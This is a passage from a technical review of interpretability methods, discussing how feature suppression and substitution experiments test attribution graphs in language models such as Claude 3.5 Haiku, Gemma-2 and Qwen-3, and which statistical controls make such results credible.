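In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

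Features for preeclampsia are active even though the word isn't in the prompt. In the graph, the patient's details activate these features, which promote features for the two symptoms. Pregnancy is the strongest input, followed by blood pressure. The graph also contains features for an alternative diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite. This symptom is common in gallbladder disease, so the result is consistent with the model turning to its second candidate diagnosis.

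The first half of this result is stronger evidence than the second. The graph specifically predicts that the symptom features will switch off, but decreased appetite accompanies many illnesses, so the model might have chosen it without relying on the gallbladder features. Suppressing those features as well would help settle this. If the model still suggested decreased appetite, the rival diagnosis probably wasn't the reason.

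### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the same overall structure in the 18-layer model but chose Haiku because its patterns were clearer, so this is a favorable case for the method.

The graph divides the addition into paths that run in parallel. In the feature names, "_" stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately".

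- **The ones-digit path** finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such numbers, "_6 + _9", which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
- **The magnitude path** finds the approximate size. Features such as "~30" and "~59" activate features for adding numbers of about the right size, and these activate a feature for sums near 92.

Another path has intermediate precision. The paths' results combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. No path has to do the whole calculation, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

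The researchers call features like "_6 + _9" lookup table features, because they store the result for a particular kind of pair. There is a mathematical reason to expect them. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs, so if it receives information about the two numbers separately, we can write it as $g(a) + h(b)$. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both brackets on the left are above its threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be too. That means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can recognize every pair that adds up to 5 in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

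The researchers set each supernode to −1 times its original value. Suppressing the ones-digit features of either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path, including "_6 + _9", the feature for sums ending in 5 and the feature for sums ending in 95. The magnitude path stayed mostly intact, including the feature for sums near 92. Suppressing "~30" or "~59" weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the ones-digit path.

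This is good evidence that the two paths are separate. If the researchers had suppressed only the ones-digit features, the magnitude path could have remained intact because it was generally harder to disturb, but the reverse experiment makes that unlikely.

When the researchers suppressed the "_6" features, the model confidently answered 98. One possible explanation is that the magnitude path kept the answer in the nineties and the model, without the 6, added 9 to 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the answer would then end in 8.

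By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. But the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

The failure matters because the graph didn't predict the doubling rule. It predicts that the answer will keep roughly the right size and lose its correct last digit, which fits both 98 and 91. The doubling rule is more specific and fits only one of them.

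A story like this can easily fit one answer by chance. Suppose suppression replaced the last digit with one of the other nine at random. The chance that the doubling rule would get at least one of the two answers right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2 \approx 21\%$$

If a researcher would have accepted any of three rules, each giving a different digit, the chance of at least one match rises to about 56%.

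The rule could still be partly right. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the last digit had become uncertain. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them even more widely. But suppressing "_6" produced a confident answer, so something may have supplied a specific wrong digit.

If the model is doubling, the most obvious mechanism is a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, which Lindsey and colleagues found in the same model. Researchers could check whether this feature switches on when they suppress "_6". If it stays off, the doubling explanation would need another mechanism.

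They could also test the rule on many other sums. For 47 + 28, which equals 75, suppressing the 7 should give 76, because 8 + 8 ends in 6. Suppressing the 8 should give 74, because 7 + 7 ends in 4. Random last digits would match the rule about one time in nine, so a few dozen sums should be enough to show whether the rule works.

### What suppression can show about parallel paths

Suppressing two paths separately can show that both affect the answer and that neither depends much on the other. To learn how the model combines them, researchers also need to suppress both at once.

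Suppose suppressing either path alone lowers the answer's logit by 2. The result of suppressing both could point to different arrangements:

| Drop when both paths are suppressed | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|
| About 4 | The paths make separate contributions that add up |
| Much more than 4 | Each path partly makes up for the loss of the other |
| About 2 | A later step needs both paths, so losing either one disables it |

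In an extreme case, each path could be enough by itself. If the model used whichever was stronger and the two were equally strong, suppressing only one would have no effect. Both would seem unused, even though suppressing them together would remove all support for the answer.

A large lead can also hide an effect. In the Dallas experiment, suppressing "state" lowered Austin's probability only from 98% to 91%. But the state features clearly had an effect, because other supernodes fell to as little as 41% of their original activity and Austin's log-odds fell by about 1.6. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability and the probability of everything else, and a drop of 1.6 would take an answer from 50% to 17%.

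An intervention may also be too weak, as with the acronym's "A" feature, which had little effect at −1 but a visible one at −5. Or the experiment may block the mechanism through which the feature works. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. If so, suppressing its features with attention frozen would change little, even if the model used them to work out which letters were still missing.

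## Substituting one concept for another

The graph implies that suppressing the Texas features will lower Austin's logit. This prediction is easy to satisfy, because almost any serious damage to the model lowers the logit of a confident answer. Substitution tests a more specific prediction, because the researcher has to name the new answer beforehand. If California features replace the Texas ones, the model should answer Sacramento, and Denver would count as a failure.

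If the intervention pushed the model from Austin to another state capital at random, it would land on Sacramento one time in 49. But models give some capitals a higher probability than others. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features without injecting anything, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave Sacramento a probability of 33%. Producing Sacramento is therefore weaker evidence of a successful swap than producing a capital the model rarely falls back on. It helps to run the suppression alone first, to see how likely the target answer already is. Suppressing the Texas features alone left no continuation above 11%, so if a Texas swap of similar strength produces Sacramento, a fallback is an unlikely explanation.

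The named answer should also be something the model still has to work out. If a researcher injected features for saying "Sacramento" and the model said it, that would show only that the features promote their own word. California features are a better choice because they alone could just as well lead to "California" or "Los Angeles". To answer "Sacramento", the model has to combine California with the request for a capital.

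### The procedure

1. Write a parallel prompt that differs only in the concept to be swapped, such as Oakland for Dallas.
2. Draw its attribution graph and find the features that play the same role as the ones to be replaced.
3. Record their layers, token positions and activations, and write down the answer that the swap should produce.
4. On the original prompt, suppress the original features.
5. In the same run, set the counterpart features to their recorded activations, or a multiple of them, at the same layers and the corresponding token.
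6. Compare the output with the named answer.

Similar labels are not enough for step 2. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for features to represent "small" and "hot", many seemed to respond only to the words. They chose the features with the most influence on the answer in the graph, and these features represented size and heat. A feature for the word's spelling might have the right label but contribute nothing to finding an opposite.

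The layers need to match because later steps read the concept at particular depths. If a feature that uses the state reads the residual stream at layer 15, injecting California at layer 18 is too late to affect it.

To swap one concept for another, the researcher needs both to suppress the original concept's features and to activate the replacement's. Suppose, for example, that the Texas features add 5 to Austin's logit, the shortcut from Dallas adds 2, and the California features add 5 to Sacramento's logit.

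| Change | Austin | Sacramento | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | Austin |
| Suppress Texas | 2 | 0 | Austin |
| Inject California | 7 | 5 | Austin |
| Both | 2 | 5 | Sacramento |

Running each half of the substitution separately also helps us interpret a success. If strongly injecting California were enough to produce Sacramento, we would know that the model can use California features on this prompt, but not that it had been using the Texas ones.

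### Swapping parts of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Oakland prompt had the same structure as the one for Dallas. Oakland features promote California features, which promote features for saying "Sacramento". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for other places, and those that aren't US states needed larger injections. A researcher who strengthens the injection until the expected capital appears gets several chances to succeed, although disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the right city. The paper presents these swaps as examples and gives no success rate. In the much smaller Gemma-2 model, the same swap to California raised Sacramento's probability to only 30%.

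The prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese allow a more demanding test. According to the graphs, the model represents the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the output language separately, so replacing one should leave the other two unchanged.

| Part replaced | Where the features are | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposite to synonym | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the same language |
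| Word: small to hot | Early layers, the token for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the same language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | A word for "large" in the new language |

All three predictions were correct. The swap from "small" to "hot" is especially informative because the heat features came from an English prompt, yet the model gave an opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. If the features had carried information specific to English, they might have shifted the French and Chinese answers toward English or failed to work in those languages.

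For the language swap, the researchers replaced features that detect the language of the text, such as features for an opening quotation mark in French. We would expect that to change the language of the output. The model still gave the opposite of "small", which is more informative than the change of language.

These swaps don't show that the model uses an identical circuit in every language. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also report swapping only one part at a time. Swapping two together would test their independence more directly. For example, if the parts are independent, putting "hot" and Chinese into the English prompt should produce a Chinese word for "cold".

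In the journal citation described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year 1995 with the help of a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should now end in 8, and the model's prediction changed to 1998.

A random change of the last digit would give an 8 one time in nine, so this result alone is fairly weak evidence. Researchers could make it much stronger by substituting lookup features for other pairs of digits and checking whether each answer ends as predicted. The result also makes more plausible one explanation from the previous section for why the model answered 98 when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6 in 36 + 59. We now know that the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 can produce an 8, but not whether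 it was active in that experiment.

### Injecting a planned word into a poem

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected to find that the model chose "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, by combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning.

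The graph shows important features active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" promote features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promote "rabbit" as the last word. If the graph is right, replacing the candidate-word features at the newline should change how the second line ends.

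The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They made this change at one token position at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. The change affected that probability only when they made it at the newline.

This is good evidence about where the planned word is stored. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to say "green" soon afterwards, injecting it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The sweep provides less evidence about the suppressed features, because they are active only at the newline and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere.

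The graph for "like", an earlier word in the line, contains the same "rabbit" features. These features promote features for making a comparison, which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also had the model rewrite the whole line after each intervention, and the line's structure changed to lead to the new last word.

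The researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in every poem, the model did so in 35 of 50 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 50 cases share 25 poems and only two words.

In the published examples, the new lines mostly make sense. After a first line about boxes of books that ends in "delight", the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The new ending doesn't rhyme with "delight". This fits the graph, in which rhyme features help choose the planned word, because injecting the word directly bypasses that choice.

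The examples also suggest that the model may prepare for the word only shortly before writing it. Three of the four published "green" lines end in "and green", a phrase that can follow almost any adjective. One "rabbit" line ends in "hare", so the injected concept can affect the line even when the word itself doesn't appear.

This kind of swap also requires the transcoder to have a feature for the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had missed the features.

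### Testing for planning in open models

A change in the words before a rhyme doesn't prove that the model chose them to suit the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's two-part definition of planning, described earlier, distinguishes producing the planned word (forward planning) from writing a context that suits it (backward planning).

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 opening lines of couplets. At the end of each opening line, they set the features for its rhyme to −3 times their original values. They also injected features for a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, at 7 times their values in that couplet. They found these multipliers by trial and error.

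The larger models' success rate of about 40% is better than it sounds, because even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. When Hanna and Ameisen also accepted rhymes that matched only in their vowels, the rates rose to about 60% with the swap and 80% without it, which supports the claim that the models plan ahead.

The evidence for backward planning was weak. The models produced the new rhyme about as often after their original wording as after the new wording. In another test, the researchers kept the new wording except for its last word and stopped steering. The models then returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new wording did not ensure the new rhyme.

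Lindsey and colleagues did not run the same test on the poems from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They show that the wording changes and give examples where it suits the injected word, but they don't measure whether the new wording makes that word more likely. Their 70% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% for Qwen-3, because they injected a particular word, whereas Hanna and Ameisen injected a rhyme sound.

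Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence of backward planning in how models choose Chinese measure words. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. A model therefore has to anticipate the noun to choose the measure word correctly.

The researchers wrote 10 sentences that call for different measure words, each stopping just before that word. They suppressed the features for one sentence's planned noun and injected those for another's. If the model plans ahead, it should switch to the other sentence's measure word. The weakest model switched in 20% of cases, and the rate rose to 52.2% with scale.

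This is a demanding test because a feature for "horse" has to make the model choose the measure word for horses, not just the word "horse". But about half of the effect remained when the researchers blocked all indirect effects, so only the rest needs an intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly.

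**Planning for short phrases.** In a few attribution graphs of couplets, features for saying a particular word were active before the model reached it. The researchers injected these features into the openings of simple children's stories and checked whether the output contained the word, made sense, and changed the preceding words to suit it. In one success, a feature for "night" led the model to write that a girl saw a cat "in the night". The 14-billion-parameter model met all three criteria in only about 10% of cases, and the smaller models did no better. Stronger steering sometimes made models insert the word where it didn't belong.

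Other attempts failed more clearly. When the researchers injected noun features from the "a/an" task into stories, models often produced the noun but rarely put an article before it. In a Spanish task where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to a lack of active features for the planned noun.

### How often swaps of facts succeed

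Birardi and Paulo ran entity swaps on Gemma-2 with four kinds of two-step questions. The questions asked for the capital of the state containing a city, who wrote the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. They let attention change in response to the swaps.

The overall success rates count the best result that a search found for each pair, so the results for fixed combinations of feature groups at the default strength are more useful for judging a graph's prediction.

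| Features swapped | Capitals | Authors | Founders | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (such as the city) | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Intermediate step (such as the state) | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Answer (such as the capital) | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate step and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Best choice for each pair, after the search | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |

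The row for the intermediate step is closest to the Texas-to-California test because the model still has to compute the answer. For capitals, only 24.1% of these swaps succeeded. Adding the answer features raised the rate to 43.6%, but those features can promote the answer directly, so some of the extra successes are weak evidence of two-step reasoning. The results for authors are the best evidence for an intermediate step, since swapping only the book changed the author in 63.3% of cases.

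Swapping more features doesn't always work better. Swapping the character features along with the book and author features reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features represent what the model reads, while the other two groups represent what it should produce.

Some swaps failed because the researchers amplified the injected features too much. The default multiplied them by 20, which could make the model output fragments of computer code. In one group of 42 failed swaps involving Oklahoma, 37 succeeded when the researchers reduced the factor to 5. Raising the factor to 50, 100 or 200 fixed none of 80 near misses.

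Other failures are more informative about the features. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, it favored "Rift", an Oculus product, over the founder's first name, Palmer. In both cases the injected concept affected the output, but the model didn't combine it correctly with the question. The "Kansas" features may represent Kansas cities, and the "Oculus" features may represent the product. Measuring only the fall in the original answer would have missed these mistakes.

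The scoring method also made some mistakes. It counted a hit if the first piece of the target word appeared anywhere in the continuation. One swap between paintings counted as a success even though "Claude" never exceeded about 6% and the original painter's name, "Georges", still dominated. Some correct answers counted as failures because the model wrote "St. Paul" instead of "Saint Paul". Researchers should therefore read a sample of the outputs as well as count hits.

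Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic feature groups with human-made groups for the Dallas graph. They tried to redirect the model to Austin from prompts about each of the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made groups for 38, again counting the best combination for each. The human-made groups used an average of 4 injected features, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups.

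### Other replications

In the joint review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings on open models. For example, Gemma-2's graph for a Dallas prompt contains both a Texas step and shortcuts straight to Austin. This supports the graph's structure in a second model but doesn't test it with a swap. The review gives no overall success rate for interventions. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that error nodes often keep researchers from tracing the important circuits, which can leave them without features to swap.

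One intervention in the review concerns grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue as "he was arrested" or as "was discarded", depending on whether "the file" belongs to the first clause or starts the next one. Hanna and Mueller found features for clause boundaries in Llama-3.2-1B, and intervening on them changed how the model continued such fragments. The graph implies which reading should become more likely, so its prediction is more specific than just that the output will change.

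*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends substitution to images. The researchers gave Gemma-3-4B a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated features for the appearance of Earth, which they had found using a second picture. Later features and the output then changed to concepts related to Earth.

However, the researchers made the change in a version of the model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, so the result supports their feature labels but doesn't show that the original model would respond the same way. They inspected the outputs by eye and reported no success rate.

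Such swaps may also be possible without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks similar to transcoders. They built a circuit-tracing method that uses the neurons directly. Swapping neurons would change parts of the original model itself, so a failed swap could not be due to a transcoder's poor reconstruction.

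## Controls for chance and general disruption

A large enough change to a model's activations at the right layer will change its output, whatever the direction. Any intervention might therefore have its effect by damaging the model. If suppressing the Texas features removes "Austin", the graph may be right, or the suppression may have caused this kind of damage. A control repeats the intervention with one thing changed, such as the direction or the token. If the control has the same effect, the original result is no evidence for the graph.

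It makes sense to start with the controls that are easiest to pass, because a result that fails them needs no further testing.

### Random directions

The researcher draws a random vector, rescales it to the length of the real change, and adds it at the same layer and token. One draw isn't enough, because a random vector may happen to affect the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, each held fixed across prompts. The main effect, measured relative to the random vectors, ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five draws, so the choice of random vector made little difference in that experiment.

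Having a larger effect than a random direction is an easy test to pass, because a random vector barely overlaps with any given direction in a high-dimensional space. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model has 2,304 dimensions, so the similarity is about 1/48. A random push of length 48 therefore moves the stream by only about 1 along the Texas direction, or any other particular direction the model uses.

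*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that a steering vector can have a larger effect than a random vector without being specific to its task. In a Qwen model, a steering vector for the target task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but a steering vector for a different task had an effect of 0.665.

Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matches its strictest controls to the real steering vectors by how much they change the output on unrelated prompts. The real vectors shifted the intended behavior by 0.124 on average, while the controls shifted it by almost nothing. This is much better evidence against general disruption than a comparison with controls matched only on length.

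### Random features

Next, the researcher replaces the chosen features with the same number of random features from the same layers. The random features have to be active on the prompt for a steering factor to affect them.

A control set with as many random features as a supernode may still perturb the model's activations less, because the supernode's features may write in similar directions and add up. Ten vectors of length 1 sum to a vector of length 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are at right angles to one another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to the control set until their combined vector is about as long as the supernode's.

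A control can also be too easy to pass if its random features come from outside the circuit. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports adding the same noise to features inside a circuit and to an equal number outside it. At one noise level, disrupting the circuit features changed the image model's loss by 1.45 to 3.40, while disrupting the others changed it by at most 0.0058. The circuit features clearly matter more, but the tracing method had selected them for their importance. To test whether their labels are right, researchers need to compare them with equally influential features that have different labels.

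### Other concepts, tokens and prompts

As a control, a researcher can inject features for an unrelated concept, such as a musical instrument, at the same strength as the California features. This shouldn't make the model answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt. Injecting Ohio features is a harder test, because the model should then answer "Columbus". If it still answered "Sacramento", the answer wouldn't depend on which state the researcher injected.

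One control is to repeat the intervention at another token. In the poem experiment, intervening on the planned word's features had an effect only at the newline. For suppression, the researcher should add the same vector at the new token instead of applying the same steering factor, because the features are probably inactive there and scaling them would change little. The last position should also attend to the new token about as strongly as to the original one. Otherwise, a weak effect may only reflect weak attention.

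One control is to apply the same intervention to an unrelated prompt. The vector that suppresses Texas shouldn't change the answer to "The opposite of small is". If it lowers the logit for "large" as much as it lowered the logit for "Austin", it probably disrupts the model generally. Researchers should compare logits because a model that was confident in its answer may still give it after the logit falls.

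### Nodes outside the claimed circuit

If a graph has captured the important steps, removing features outside it should have little effect on the answer. The test requires removing these features rather than amplifying them, because the graph implies only that their current activity contributes little. Raising one to 20 times its usual activation could change the answer even if the graph is right.

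*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a statistical test to check whether removing the proposed circuit does more damage than removing random circuits. The test is easier to pass if the random circuits all come from outside the proposed one, because circuits drawn from the whole model may include some of its important parts.

### A worked control for swapped facts

Birardi and Paulo ran controls for their entity swaps on Gemma-2. By default, a swap used a multiplier of −2 for the original entity's features and 20 for the new entity's. For each pair of entities, they drew three random sets of features, each with the same number of features in each layer as the labeled set. They excluded features from any labeled group related to the task.

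They also tried a control using the graph's most influential features, with the same total influence as the labeled set. In every condition, they searched for a better strength if the default failed. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the new answer.

| Features changed | Capitals | Authors | Founders | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, best of seven combinations | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
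| Labeled, all three groups together | 43.1% | 15.6% | 25.8% | 11.1% |
| Random, best of three sets | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Most influential | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The comparison in the first row unfairly favors the labeled features, because they got seven tries while the random ones got three and the most influential ones got one. In the second row, the labeled features get a single combination and still do better than both controls. The evidence is weakest for painters, where the control with influential features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, even the best labeled combination didn't do significantly better (16.1% against 7.1%, p = 0.23).

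The paper's tables give inconsistent success rates for the random features on capitals. One gives an average of 4.6% for single sets at the default strength, which can't be right if the best of three sets succeeded for only 0.7% of pairs. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, because even at 4.6% per set, seven tries could succeed for at most 32% of pairs, compared with 69.8% for the labeled features before the search for better strengths.

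In an earlier version of their control on the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo used the supernode labels to divide the most influential features into subsets, then counted the best subset. With the top 200 features, this control succeeded for 82% of the other states. When the researchers changed all 200 together instead, the rate fell to 2%. They conclude that the labels had given the control an unfair advantage. However, the new version also had fewer tries, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

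The next table shows the most useful finding, which is how often the original answer disappeared when the researchers used all three feature groups at the default strengths.

| Features changed | Capitals | Authors | Founders | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 92.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 37.8% |
| Random | 83.4% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labeled ones did. So in a swap like this, losing the original answer is not evidence that the labels are right. The random runs also multiplied some features by 20, so they don't show that suppressing random features alone would remove the answer. An experiment that only suppresses features needs its own random control.

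Checking whether the new answer's logit overtakes the original's isn't much better. With random features, this happened at some point in 69% to 89% of runs, depending on the domain. The model rarely gave the new answer in these runs, because some other word usually had a higher logit than either.

The controls support the claim that the labeled features carry information about particular entities and that the model can use this information. The number of features, their layers and their total influence can't explain the results for capitals, authors and founders. The random sets weren't matched on the length of the combined vector, but they removed the original answer so often that these interventions are very unlikely to have been too weak to matter.

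For each original state, the researchers injected features for 49 different states, and an injection succeeded only if the model gave the injected state's capital. Features that always pushed the model toward the same capital would have succeeded only once per original state. The controls don't establish that the model uses the path in the graph, though, because many successful swaps included the answer features.

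### When another task's circuit does as much damage

A circuit can beat a random control without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. These circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of features.

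For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components they kept in at least half of the examples. They then set those components' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on new examples.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

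$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means the other tasks' circuits do as much damage, on average, as the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of ranking components and 5.4 with another.

With the first method, the circuits had easily passed the random control. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type, and the difference averaged 56% of the original accuracy. The circuits contained components that the model needed, but it needed most of them for the other tasks too. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks.

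This result doesn't directly apply to features, because an MLP block can contain thousands of neurons with different functions. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. For features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2, they found an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with −0.2% for circuits of whole components in the same model.

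Features were therefore much more specific, but removing them still caused some general damage. On four of the tasks, removing the task's own features eliminated 55% to 100% of the original accuracy, and removing another task's features eliminated 26% to 31%. Without that comparison, a researcher would attribute the whole loss to the circuit.

The features also varied a lot between examples of the same task. In a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. So a successful test on one prompt's graph may be weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts of the same kind.

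Li and Subramani tested autoencoders that reconstruct the residual stream, not cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct MLP outputs. Their results are a reason to expect some specificity from an attribution graph's features, but researchers still have to measure it.

### Repeated trials and unreadable graphs

The number of random controls limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a result with those from $B$ randomized versions, such as models with random weights. If $k$ of them do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

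$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With three random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, so no single swap by Birardi and Paulo could be significant by itself. Their evidence comes from combining many pairs. A single swap needs at least 19 random sets to reach a p-value of 0.05, and at least 99 to reach 0.01.

The right random control depends on the claim. Intervening on random features from a trained transcoder can't show whether training its decoder mattered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with decoder vectors frozen in random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a causal editing test. Successful edits alone therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's real features. For attribution graphs, repeating a feature swap with a transcoder whose decoder is frozen in the same way would test whether training the decoder mattered.

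A claim about how a model handles a kind of question also needs to be tested on several prompts. Ten successes in ten independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten prompts that differ only in the name of a city provide less evidence, since they may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

Testing on different kinds of questions can also reveal a poor measure of success. Birardi and Paulo checked whether the new answer's logit ever rose above its original value. In one group of capital swaps, it did for 92% of labeled sets and 29% of random ones. In the corresponding group of author swaps, the rates were 92% and 89%, so they stopped using this check as a main measure.

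Researchers should report failures at every stage, including prompts whose graphs they couldn't read. Suppose a researcher tries 100 prompts, gets 25 readable graphs (about the share that Lindsey and colleagues found useful), and confirms the predictions from 20 of them. The success rate is 80% among readable graphs but 20% among all prompts. The researcher can't assume that the 80% rate would hold for the other 75 prompts, because the readable graphs may be the ones for which the model's computation is simple.

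*DifFRACT* gives some of the numbers needed to judge how selectively its case studies were chosen. They came from a search through roughly 2,000 features and about 150 graphs. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This rule still favors graphs that people can interpret.

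## Scoring agreement over many interventions

Researchers can estimate how often attribution graphs are right by intervening on every feature in a graph, including those they wouldn't choose for a case study, and comparing all the predictions with the measured effects. Case studies can't provide this estimate because researchers choose the prompts and features, and often the layers, separately for each experiment.

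### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on a sample of 20 prompts, using constrained patching over several ranges of layers. After each ablation, they measured the KL divergence between the model's original output distribution and the new one. They checked how well three numbers, all known before the intervention, predicted this divergence: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence on the logit through all paths.

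Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the direct edge and then the activation. Adding the graphs' multi-step paths to the direct edges shouldn't have improved the predictions if those paths were fictional, so the result is evidence that at least some of them exist in the original model.

They also tested pairs of features. They ablated each source feature from its own layer to two layers later and recorded the change in each later feature $t$ as a fraction of its original activation:

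$$E_{s\to t} = \frac{|a_t^{\text{ablated}} - a_t|}{a_t}$$

Averaged over the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between this effect and the graph's influence score was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For roughly bell-shaped data, a value of 0.72 means that when two pairs are picked at random, the one with the higher influence score also has the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

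That is a useful level of accuracy, but we don't know how much of it requires a graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with simpler predictors for effects on the output, but for feature pairs they report only the one correlation. Features that are close together in the model may affect each other more, so ranking the pairs by distance alone might also do better than chance.

### What the correlations leave untested

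**The logarithmic scale.** For the output test, Ameisen and colleagues took the logarithm of both the predictor and the KL divergence before correlating them. There is a good reason to do this. If an ablation changes the logits by small amounts $\delta_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

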